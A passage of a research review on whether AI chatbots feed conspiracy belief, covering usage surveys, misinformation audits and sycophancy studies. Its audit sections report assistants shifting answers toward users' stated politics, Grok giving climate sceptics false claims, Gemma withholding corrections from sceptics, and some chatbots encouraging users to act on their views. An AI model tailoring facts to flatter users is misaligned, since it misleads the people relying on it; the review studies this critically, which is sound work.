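ChatGPT has by far the largest audience. In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they had used it, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). The figures were 24% for Gemini, 17% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. The Italian Facebook data alone covered 39 conspiracy pages, and people choosing an assistant have a much narrower range. Some overtly political chatbots have appeared on conservative social media sites, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, but none of the products in Pew's figures is overtly political, except perhaps Grok.

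People also use assistants much less for news than for other things. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) found that in June 2026, 4% of American adults often got news from a chatbot, 15% sometimes did, and 61% never did. Three quarters got news from social media at least sometimes.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. In Britain, as many as 13% of eligible voters may have used AI to help them choose in the 2024 election, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025).

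The estimates probably differ partly because some count people who came across political information without looking for it. *Where Americans get and trust political information* (Shin, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,954 Americans from October 2025. About two in ten had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, but only a third of those 682 people had used one to find information about politics. That is roughly 8% of everyone surveyed, the same as the lowest estimate. Of the 682, 41% had asked for personal advice, a category that includes health, so statistics on news or politics might miss questions about vaccine safety.

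Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to have used chatbots for political information (19% and 22%). About one in ten people in each party trusted chatbots most of the time on politics, even though more than half of Democrats and only a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media.

The news outlets an assistant cites may still affect whether people trust its answer. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with twenty people who got news from AI, all of whom preferred it to going directly to a publisher. They found it convenient and less biased, and some trusted an answer because it cited an outlet they trusted, such as CNN, often without opening the link. A reader who distrusts CNN could trust the same answer less because of that citation.

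### People high and low in conspiracy belief

None of those surveys compares people by conspiracy mentality, but an experiment by Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, does. People who believed in conspiracies trusted a chatbot that offered both sides of an argument, contrary to what the researchers expected.

The participants were Americans from a survey panel who scored either above 4 or below 2 on a five-point scale of general belief in conspiracies. After exclusions, 84 high scorers and 93 low scorers remained. They used Infobot, a program that showed them eight headlines about climate change, four from a mainstream viewpoint and four from an "alternative" one, and summarised whichever they clicked. Everyone had to read at least four. High scorers then rated their trust in Infobot at 5.48 out of 7 on average, and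 low scorers at 4.39. High scorers were also more willing to use such a bot again, and this gap was wider, at 5.86 against 4.05.

Alternative articles made up 45% of what high scorers read and 43% of what low scorers read, so their choices hardly differed. High scorers spent less time on three of the four mainstream articles, averaging 13 seconds on one of them compared with 30 for low scorers. But they also spent less time on one of the alternative articles, so they may simply have read faster.

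This is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Grok, because Infobot wrote no answers of its own and contradicted nobody. Dubey and colleagues attribute its popularity to its giving half its space to views that many people high in conspiracy belief feel the mainstream media leave out. The same people might rate an assistant very differently if it told them they were wrong.

Another, simpler explanation for the equal choice of articles is that the two groups believed about equally that human activity causes global warming, so the mainstream headlines weren't especially unwelcome to the high scorers. A second study corrected for this by recruiting 23 people who believed in conspiracies about climate change and 35 who did not. The believers again trusted Infobot more (5.54 against 4.54), but Dubey and colleagues could not recover which group had read which articles, so they could not properly test selective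 exposure.

The groups also differed in age, with half of the high scorers between 26 and 40, compared with 17% of the low scorers. The comparison of trust did not adjust for this. Younger Americans in general trust chatbots more. In Shin's survey, 17% of adults under 30 trusted them on politics, compared with 6% of those over 64.

Excluding participants may have widened the gap. Dubey and colleagues' published age percentages do not match whole numbers of people at the final group sizes, but they do if the groups began with about 181 high scorers and 132 low scorers. If so, more than half of the high scorers and under a third of the low scorers were excluded for going too fast, taking too long or reading too little. Those who remained may have been the people who liked the bot.

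### Choosing an assistant for money

In the working paper *Political identity drives choice of large language models* (2026), Heseltine, Bail and colleagues tested directly whether politics affects people's choice of assistant. The 1,884 American participants first judged answers from four AI systems, and later chose one of the systems for a task that paid them for accuracy. The experiment randomized whether they saw brand names or neutral labels, and whether they saw answers on politics or on general knowledge first. Törnberg and colleagues, whose team includes all five of the paper's researchers, used the results to set up their simulation of diverging assistants.

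Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the paid one. Payment did not remove the gap, but it may not be what widened it, because participants had already formed an impression of each system before the paid choice.

A gap of 19.9 points is modest. If there were only two assistants and the parties mirrored each other, about 60% of each party would choose the assistant their party preferred and 40% the other. That is a preference of 1.5 to 1, weaker than the nearly 2 to 1 preference for agreeable articles in the pooled laboratory studies of selective exposure.

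People were more loyal to their own earlier choice than to their party's. Of the participants, 71% returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among the four. Törnberg and colleagues convert this rate into a parameter for their simulation, and also report the parameter separately for participants who saw brand names and those who did not. Converting these parameters back into rates gives about 77% returning with names and 65% without. A famous name evidently helps, but most of the loyalty formed without one. Törnberg and colleagues caution that this loyalty may not be habit, since people may return to a system because it gave good answers.

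The same caution applies to the partisan gap. A Republican who picks Grok to earn more, believing it is the most accurate system, is responding to the incentive as intended. So even with the payment, the choice doesn't show whether someone wants agreeable answers or believes the agreeable system is right. People who follow conspiracy pages also usually believe those pages are right.

People may also not get the slant they think they are choosing. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study in which Americans rated Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing of those from the major models released by late summer 2025. It also reports that even Democrats saw a slant in almost all the models. Republicans who picked Grok by name may have chosen it more for its owner, Elon Musk, than for its answers. The choice experiment could help to settle this, because some participants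 saw no names, but Törnberg and colleagues do not report separate gaps for participants who saw names and those who did not.

Republicans do not seem to choose Grok because they dislike its rivals. In the May 2026 poll reported by Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. People can divide more sharply when the choice is openly political, at least on the left. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals picked a left-leaning fact-checking bot, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

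### Asking Grok or Perplexity on X

On X, people can tag an AI bot under a post and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers all 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind made to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search engine, between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

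This contrast is useful because both bots worked on X. A surplus of Republicans there would have given both bots a Republican audience, so it would not explain the difference between them. The contrast also reflects what people did outside an experiment, although people who ask a bot in public are partly performing for other readers.

Sorting between the two bots affected what people were told less than sorting between a conspiracy page and a science page would. The bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, while on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other called it false. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The sample is too small for the three-point difference to show that either bot was more accurate. On this evidence, Republicans who preferred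 Grok were not choosing a noticeably less accurate checker.

An assistant's name can affect whether people accept its answers. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact checks when they knew Grok had written them. Perplexity's name had no such effect.

Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Democrats seem to have been looking for evidence to use against the other side. Republicans were checking their own side more than their opponents, which selective exposure would not predict. But Republicans may write more of the posts that get attention on X, which would lead everyone to ask about Republican posts more often.

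*Fact-check?* (2026), a study of verification requests, describes these requests in its classification instructions as almost always a bare "is this true?" that doesn't show what the person thinks. This need not conflict with the finding in *@GrokSet* that people often want Grok to settle a political argument. Fact-check requests make up only 7.6% of interactions with the two bots, and a neutral question under an opponent's post can be a way of arguing. Any bias is in which posts people choose to question.

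### Party as a stand-in for source diet

The original Facebook claim was about people who follow unsubstantiated sources, whereas most of this evidence is about Republicans and Democrats. The two are related, since Trump supporters were twice as likely as Biden supporters to visit an untrustworthy site in the 2020 browsing records. But if partisans sorted themselves among assistants only as much as they did in the choice experiment, very little of that difference would appear between the assistants' audiences.

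Suppose that the parties are equally large, and that 40% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats visit untrustworthy sites. Assistant A attracts 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats, and everyone else uses assistant B. If visitors and non-visitors within each party choose alike, the share of each audience that visits untrustworthy sites is

**A: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%**

**B: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 28%**

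A researcher who knew only which assistant people used would learn almost nothing about which sources they use. Even if every Republican used A and every Democrat used B, 40% of A's users and 20% of B's would have this habit, so most of A's users still would not.

The assumption that visitors and non-visitors choose assistants in the same way is doubtful. Republicans who read conspiracy sites may be much keener on Grok than other Republicans are, in which case comparing parties would miss most of the sorting that matters here. Browsing records covering both the sites and the assistants each person uses could show this, but the American panels from 2016 and 2020 ended before ChatGPT existed.

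Party is also a poor proxy for conspiracy mentality. In Dubey and colleagues' first study, high scorers on conspiracy belief averaged 6.6 on a scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 10 (extremely conservative), and low scorers averaged 4.8. Scores within each group varied by more than this 1.8-point gap, so many people high in conspiracy belief were moderates or liberals. A study that looks only for partisan sorting would misclassify them.

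### What people type

People can favour their own side through the questions they ask an assistant. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three online studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. The prompts that people wrote themselves, in two samples of 508 and 533 people, showed limited evidence of selective exposure and no sign that people avoided opposing views. In another of the studies, 495 people selected arguments from previews of ChatGPT's responses, and they chose more that agreed with their views than disagreed.

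The project also measured need for cognitive closure, which the Facebook researchers had used to explain why conspiracy users avoided scrutiny, and found no consistent relationship with selective exposure. People with more intellectual humility, who more readily accept that they might be wrong, were more open to information on either side.

An earlier experiment had seemed to show that people ask more one-sided questions of a chat system than of a search engine. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a disputed policy, such as forgiving student debt, and write a short essay about it. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a chat system running on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents, and everyone had to make at least three queries.

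Sharma and colleagues took the percentage of a person's queries that leaned towards their existing view and subtracted the percentage that leaned against it. A second experiment added chat systems biased for or against the user's view.

| System | Average lean of queries towards the user's view |
|---|---|
| Web search | 1.5 points |
| Neutral chat, without source links | 15.0 points |
| Neutral chat, with source links | 16.2 points |
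| Chat that favoured the user's view | 42.9 points |
| Chat that opposed the user's view | 12.3 points |

The results for neutral chat are closer to those of the ChatGPT project than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Across the first experiment, about 20% of queries leaned towards the person's view, 5% leaned against it, and the rest did neither. People using chat made about 3.5 queries each, so the 15-point difference amounts to about one extra supportive query for every two people. Without a web search group for comparison, a reader of those queries might well have called the evidence limited.

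The comparison with web search also omits the step where searchers make most of their choices. A searcher can type a neutral query and then pick from the results. Sharma and colleagues' web users did this, opening an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with their views and 3.3 that disagreed. People using chat had no such list, so they could show a preference only in what they asked or what they paid attention to afterwards. When the ChatGPT project let people pick from a set of arguments, the preference was clear again. Selective exposure seems clearest where people can see the options and tell which side each one is on.

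Some of the extra lean probably comes from how people talk in conversation. People tend to type keywords into a search box, whereas one chat user included a complaint about greedy, overpriced American colleges in a question on student debt. The three-query minimum may also have contributed, since users satisfied with the first answer had to think of more questions.

The chat system that agreed with its users had a much larger effect, nearly tripling the lean of their questions. Part of this may be turn-taking, in which the system offers an argument for the user's side, the user accepts ("Yeah, give me that information please"), and that reply counts as another one-sided query. Even so, the simulation by Chandra and colleagues leaves this effect out. Their simulated user voices an opinion only as often as she believes it, whereas agreement here made people ask one-sided questions before their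 beliefs had changed much. A real spiral could therefore start more easily than the simulated one.

The two projects got different results when the assistant contradicted the user. In a ChatGPT study with 970 people, contradictory responses seemed the least credible and led people to seek more information on their own side. Sharma and colleagues' opposing system had no such effect. A more charitable reading of the ChatGPT result is that people who had just read only the other side's case wanted to read their own side's too. Researchers would still count that as selective exposure.

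When the chat system was neutral, participants' attitudes barely changed despite their one-sided questions, and their essays favoured their own side by about 35 points whichever system they had used. However, chat users afterwards showed a stronger preference for an article that agreed with them over one that did not. In the British study of election information, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained as much knowledge as those who searched the web, so any slant in their questions did not stop them from learning.

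Sharma and colleagues chose policy disputes on which an assistant can honestly give good arguments for either side, so a one-sided question about student debt can get a true, one-sided answer. But there is no proof that vaccines contain microchips, so the danger of asking an assistant for it depends on whether the assistant responds with false evidence.

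## Audits of what assistants tell different users

Audits measure how often assistants supply false claims. Most use prompts that don't indicate who is asking, so they give an error rate for users in general. A few vary who appears to be asking, which tests the Facebook pattern more closely. Followers of conspiracy pages will get more false claims from assistants than other people do only if they ask different questions or get different answers to the same ones.

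### Error rates for everyone

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, regularly tests the leading chatbots. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims in circulation and put each to every chatbot in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumes it is true and asks for details, and a "malign" prompt tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation. The analysts mark each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a warning to be cautious counts as misinformation.

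NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. Chatbots that used to decline questions about recent events began looking up the answers, and some of what they found came from Russian disinformation networks.

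The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that debunks also became more common. The table adds the figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and its last column excludes non-responses.

| Month | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
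| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Among the answers that chatbots gave, the error rate rose over the year from 26% to 35%, well short of doubling. The right comparison depends on what people do when a chatbot declines to answer, since some will drop the question and others will turn to a worse source.

The rates also vary a lot from month to month. False answers rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the whole year. The chatbots are unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks, so the rise probably came from the choice of claims. With only ten claims, a single one that drew a false answer from every chatbot on every prompt would add ten points. For the same reason, the January 2026 rate of just over 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) is weak evidence of improvement. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in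 May, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives a far more positive picture, although NewsGuard helped run the test. In July 2026, the researchers asked the six most used chatbots in the United States a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

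NewsGuard also found a debunk rate of three quarters in July 2025, so the difference between its report and NPR's is partly in the headlines. NPR had good reason to be kinder because it compared the chatbots with ordinary search. Chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links below them.

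Any such figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts, and NPR's test had no malicious ones. In April 2026 NewsGuard tested Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, on ten false claims about the war in Iran. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* gives Le Chat's error rates as about 10% for neutral prompts, 60% for leading ones and 80% for malicious ones. These average to the 50% that NewsGuard announced. Without the malicious prompts, the average would have been 35%.

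NPR scored more strictly, counting an answer as a debunk only if it rejected the false claim at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to a magazine that had never published it, and its answer cast no doubt on the story until the sixth paragraph.

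### Claims too new for a fact-check

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published a less favourable analysis in August 2026. From February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing an article on it. They asked again afterwards. In five months they found 39 major errors.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so there is no error rate to compare with NewsGuard's. Its list of errors has 39 entries, 33 from before publication and six from after, and many cover more than one model. Of the 33, 27 concern pictures or video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

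OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the consumer products, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. That objection is reasonable, because a model that cannot open an image may have to guess what it shows.

The list still allows a rough comparison between assistants, because Full Fact says it put each question to all of them. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries from before publication, and ChatGPT in nine. Renault and colleagues found Grok about as accurate as Perplexity on posts on X, but Full Fact's material was newer and mostly visual. If Grok is worse with such material, people who prefer it would see more false claims even if it treated all its users alike.

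After Full Fact published, several of the errors disappeared, and some of the corrected answers cited its articles. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture now rejected it. Web search can only find a correction that somebody has written, which helps explain why chatbots did better in NPR's test of older stories. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has also found more errors where there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones.

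This could bring back some of the effect of the sources people follow. A woman who follows conspiracy pages probably sees a new rumour days before most people, and may ask an assistant about it before any fact-checker has looked at it. Her neighbour hears the rumour a week later, asks the same question and gets a correction.

Older conspiracy theories ought to be easier for chat assistants to answer questions about. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) asked assistants about five well-known theories, including chemtrails and the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. They also asked about four that were new when they collected their data in November 2024, such as the claim that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton. They posed as a "casually curious" user who had heard about a theory and wanted to know more. Some questions were neutral, and others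 assumed the theory was true, like "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

The answers varied considerably by chatbot and by theory. FitzGerald and colleagues concluded that companies had protected their products selectively, taking the most care with theories that could make a chatbot look racist and with national traumas such as 9/11. If so, a person curious about the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white populations, would get a firmer answer than someone curious about a less sensitive theory.

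FitzGerald and colleagues tested systems that are now very old, including ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Grok-2 Mini, which they also ran in a "fun mode" that X soon removed. Their results therefore don't show how today's chatbots rank. They also worry that bluntly shutting down a user's questions could do nearly as much harm as endorsing a theory, partly because corrections can backfire. Later experiments have mostly failed to find that effect, so a plain correction is probably safer than they suggest. This reasoning doesn't extend to refusals, which don't correct anything.

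### The wording of a question

Le Chat's error rate rose from 10% to 60% when the question assumed that the false claim was true. The test covered one chatbot and ten claims, so the increase was from roughly one claim to six. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends leading prompts by saying that some users come to a chatbot to validate what they already believe.

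How much this matters depends on how often believers word their questions that way. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment on policy disputes, about 20% of people's queries leaned towards their existing view. Suppose that a believer assumes the false claim in one question out of five and asks neutrally the rest of the time, while a doubter always asks neutrally. At Le Chat's rates, the shares of their questions that bring back a false claim are

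**believer: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%**

**doubter: 10%**

The believer would see false claims twice as often, even though the assistant has no information about either user. The gap would be smaller if believers mostly asked "is this true?", as people who question posts on X usually do.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports the same weakness in a larger test on ordinary news. Each day in February 2026, researchers wrote questions based on that day's BBC stories. Four leading models answered 88% to 96% of the American and Canadian questions correctly. When the researchers planted one false detail in each question, such as a wrong attribution, accuracy fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4).

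Models that flagged more false details did not always answer more accurately. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the planted errors but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Grok 4 flagged 59% but gave the right final answer more often, because its searches often found the correct facts. A reader who saw Gemini's warning might be less misled than its score suggests. The planted errors were small factual slips that anyone could make. People who read a lot of false stories presumably bring more of them to a conversation, but the test did not simulate such users.

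Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested how models respond when users state their beliefs. Their 160 prompts covered ten topics, from abortion to gravity, and six models answered each prompt ten times. In the most relevant condition, the user states a belief and then asks a yes-or-no question about it, without asking for support. Each belief is paired with its opposite, so one user believes that gravity pulls objects to the ground and another believes that it doesn't. A model that ignored the stated belief and always answered correctly would therefore agree with users half the time, and a higher rate is a sign of accommodation.

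The models leaned towards the user's belief, even on factual topics, and Adas and colleagues conclude that framing can outweigh factual consistency. But some of their prompts told the model to focus on evidence for or against the user's view, and a model that gives a one-sided answer to those is doing what the user asked. The factual topics are also poorly suited to this test, since they include ones few people dispute, such as the angles of a triangle. Adas and colleagues class climate change, which people do dispute, as a matter of opinion.

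### Users who reveal their politics

A leading question contains the false claim, but an assistant could also answer a neutral question differently if it picked up the user's leanings from earlier remarks. Several audits in 2026 looked for this.

*AI Pandering* (2026), a working paper from March, tested ChatGPT and Grok on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Language models played the users. Each took on a political persona and held a conversation of several turns without naming its ideology, so the chatbot had to infer it from what the persona said. The study measured three things:

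- which news sources the chatbot recommended
- whether it moved towards endorsing the view the user began with
- how confident it sounded about the same factual claim when talking to different users

All three varied with the user's apparent politics. Liberal and conservative personas got different news sources, and the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. The effect appeared quickly. It was strongest with extreme and confrontational personas, according to a fuller abstract of *AI Pandering*. In some replies, the chatbots even encouraged users to act on their views in the real world.

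The 60% to 90% range is hard to interpret without knowing how often an accurate assistant would agree with the personas. Suppose half of them trust vaccines and half think vaccines are dangerous. An assistant that always stated the scientific consensus would agree with everyone in the first half and nobody in the second, for an agreement rate of 50%. An overall rate of 60% would mean it also agreed with a fifth of the sceptics, and a rate of 90% would mean it agreed with four fifths of them. On immigration, much of the disagreement is about values, so there may be no correct answer.

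The news recommendations may matter more for which sources people use. *AI Pandering* comes very close to the direct test of personalised news that CJR had found missing, though it relied on conversations rather than an assistant's stored notes. An assistant that sends conservatives to conservative outlets and liberals to liberal ones would help to recreate the divide in the sources people see on social media, though a partisan outlet isn't necessarily an unsubstantiated source.

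Because a language model improvised the user's side, two personas could differ in tone and argument as well as in politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, avoided this problem with fixed scripts, in which the users were identical except for a randomly assigned view of the topic. He registered his plan before collecting data from 7,500 conversations with six systems.

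On climate change, for example, each user held one of five positions, from strongly sceptical of the science to strongly accepting of it. The user greeted the system, explained why the subject was on their mind, gave their opinion over several turns and thanked it. Every user then asked the same test question, followed by two requests for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10, with 10 for the view that warming is serious and caused by humans. A control group asked the question without revealing anything first.

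| System | User who revealed nothing | Strongly sceptical user | Strongly accepting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 |

Four of the six systems gave climate sceptics almost exactly the same answers as other users. For those four, this is good evidence against the idea that an assistant supplies more falsehoods to people already inclined to believe them. A test on vaccine safety supported the climate results, and all six systems condemned Nazism even when responding to a sympathiser.

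Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download, seldom told sceptics anything false but often took no position. It took a position in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two groups of sceptics, compared with at least 96% for other users. The sceptics therefore missed about half of the corrections they would otherwise have received, which an audit that counted only false statements would not detect.

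Grok gave climate sceptics some false claims. Most of its answers to them said that humans are warming the planet but played down the danger. Between 22% and 31% of its answers to sceptics, depending on how sceptical the user was, said that the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

This may not be simple flattery, because Grok's score also fell for users who strongly accepted the science, from 9.64 to 8.35, whereas flattery alone would have raised it to 10. On abortion, Grok was the only system that argued against strongly liberal users while they were still explaining their views. Its answers seem to lean conservative, more so once the conversation turns political, and also to go along with conservative users. Whatever the cause, climate sceptics who use Grok see more false claims than those who use ChatGPT, though far fewer Americans use Grok.

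The same systems adapted their answers to the user much more when the question had no factual answer. All of them moved towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On abortion, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives, on a scale where 10 meant legal in all cases. DeepSeek refused to take a side in about three quarters of its answers, but when it took one, its averages ran from 8.21 down to 0.09. The systems were evidently able to flatter users, and something in the training or instructions of most systems kept them from doing so on climate change.

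### Why the two audits disagree

*AI Pandering* describes chatbots that distort facts to suit the user, while Timoneda describes several that hardly do so. The two studies tested different versions of the systems, about four months apart, and versions can differ a lot. For example, when Timoneda tried the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, it accommodated both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives on the same script.

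The audits also differed in which part of a conversation they examined. Timoneda's main results come from direct questions, but he separately scored earlier replies in the abortion conversations, given while users were stating their opinions. In the last of these replies, DeepSeek averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, although it then declined most of the direct questions. A measure of whether the chatbot moves towards the user over a whole conversation would detect this difference. The additional analysis covered only abortion, so it is unclear whether climate sceptics also received sympathetic replies before the firm answer at the end.

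Arguing with an assistant seems to have a different effect from asking it again. Timoneda's users pressed for a direct answer without saying which answer they wanted, and on climate change this moved Grok and Gemma closer to the consensus. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to re-examine the evidence usually improves its answer. But Timoneda also cites an audit by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. The confrontational personas in *AI Pandering* presumably argued in a similar way. A committed follower of conspiracy pages who argues back may therefore get worse answers than Timoneda's polite sceptic.

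### What an assistant remembers

In these two audits, users mostly revealed information about themselves in the conversation. A stored memory could affect every later answer, including answers on subjects the user has never raised before.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT two sets of opinions on abortion, gun rights, diversity programmes and vaccination, one typical of Republicans and the other of Democrats. They supplied the opinions either through memory or through custom instructions, a settings page where users describe themselves. ChatGPT saved nothing to memory when they repeated the statements ten times, but it did save opinions when they discussed the reasons for them. For the Democratic persona, ChatGPT took eight messages to save a view on abortion, then saved the next two opinions at once.

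The researchers then started new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic persona mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. Answers to a persona with no stated opinions most resembled those given to the Democratic persona with custom instructions.

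This shows that stored opinions can carry over into unrelated answers, at least in the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT. Some of the difference could be chance, because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time and the study used one account for each persona with memory and only eight questions. More importantly, the questions were about priorities, so an answer that puts the economy before the climate isn't false. The study did not test whether ChatGPT would make more false claims about vaccines to the persona worried about vaccination.

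Answers also vary with the user's language, which reveals little about the user's beliefs. In the Stanford audit, average accuracy was 79.3% for news from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. The models could read Hindi well enough, but their searches often returned English pages on the same general subject. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English. In a study that mixed languages, differences this large could easily hide a modest effect of the mix of sources users consume.

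### Tone, emphasis and false claims

An assistant can adapt its answer to a user with or without making false claims. Suppose a mother tells an assistant she is nervous about the measles vaccine and asks whether it is safe. The assistant might say that her worry is understandable and then give the usual facts. It might give the same facts but spend most of the answer on side effects. Or it might falsely tell her that scientists are divided over whether the vaccine causes autism.

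Many audits count all three as sycophancy, which overstates how much sycophancy matters for false beliefs. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found a change of emphasis. The agreement and validation in *AI Pandering* could be any of the three, but its finding on confidence is closer to a change of fact, because an assistant that tells one user a claim is well established and another that it is uncertain must mislead at least one of them. Timoneda's climate scores are the clearest test of factual change, but a middling score could still mean that Grok had the cause right and the severity wrong.

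A change of emphasis can still do harm, as with the accurate but misleading vaccine headline on Facebook and the truthful sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. An audit that checks each sentence for truth would miss both. *AI Pandering* and Timoneda score whole answers, which better reflects what a reader would take away but relies more on the scorer's judgement. A human coder who checked 700 of Timoneda's classifications was within one point of the language models 78% of the time. That is precise enough to detect Grok's drop of nearly three points, but not to draw conclusions from Claude's change of a tenth of a point.

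### Scripted users and real ones

The scripted sceptic states an opinion over a few turns, asks one broad question and accepts the answer. A real sceptic can leave, come back angry the next day, or paste in an article and demand a response to a specific paragraph. She may have decided years ago whether climate change is real, and want to know instead why a particular weather station was moved. Auditors fix the question so that they can compare the answers, but this removes most of what a person's reading would contribute to the conversation. Later research on conversation logs can check whether assistants accommodate real users in the same way.

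These audits also define their users by opinions or party, and none simulates a user who reads the same sources as actual followers of conspiracy pages. Someone with a strong conspiracy mentality might write quite differently from a typical Republican, and an assistant might respond to that difference. Timoneda, like Full Fact, tested the commercial models through developer access, so the consumer apps may behave differently. He also tested Gemma rather than Gemini, the assistant that most of Google's users have.

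Above all, an audit can't measure the acceptance rate, because it involves no real users. It can measure how often an assistant offers a false claim to each kind of user, which is part of the encounter rate. GPT-5.5 told the sceptics in Timoneda's scripts that humans are dangerously warming the planet, but its score would have been the same if every real sceptic who read that answer had rejected it.

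## Experiments on what people come to believe

Experiments with people can measure how far they accept a claim, which audits cannot. Researchers usually ask participants how strongly they believe a claim, have them talk to an assistant about it, and ask again. Everyone in a group encounters the claim, so the differences between them are in how far they accept it.

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would record what people habitually read and watch, give them all the same conversation, and compare those who use unsubstantiated sources with those who don't. The closest study is *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025). Late in 2024, 1,265 Americans rated political statements on a five-point scale, read three other responses, and rated the statements again. For some participants, one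 of the three responses came from a bot. It made an accurate argument tailored to the news outlets that a statistical model predicted the participant preferred.

Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it. (A table in the paper reverses these figures, apparently by mistake.) People who were sceptical of the media moved about as far as everyone else, which is mildly encouraging, since they are probably more likely to use unsubstantiated sources. But the experiment relied on guesses about people's favourite outlets rather than records of what they read. It also had no untailored bot for comparison, so it can't show whether matching the outlets helped.

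Other experiments measured beliefs and attitudes that probably correlate with which sources people use, such as how firmly they believe a theory, how many other theories they believe, and whether they trust institutions.

### Talking believers out of a theory

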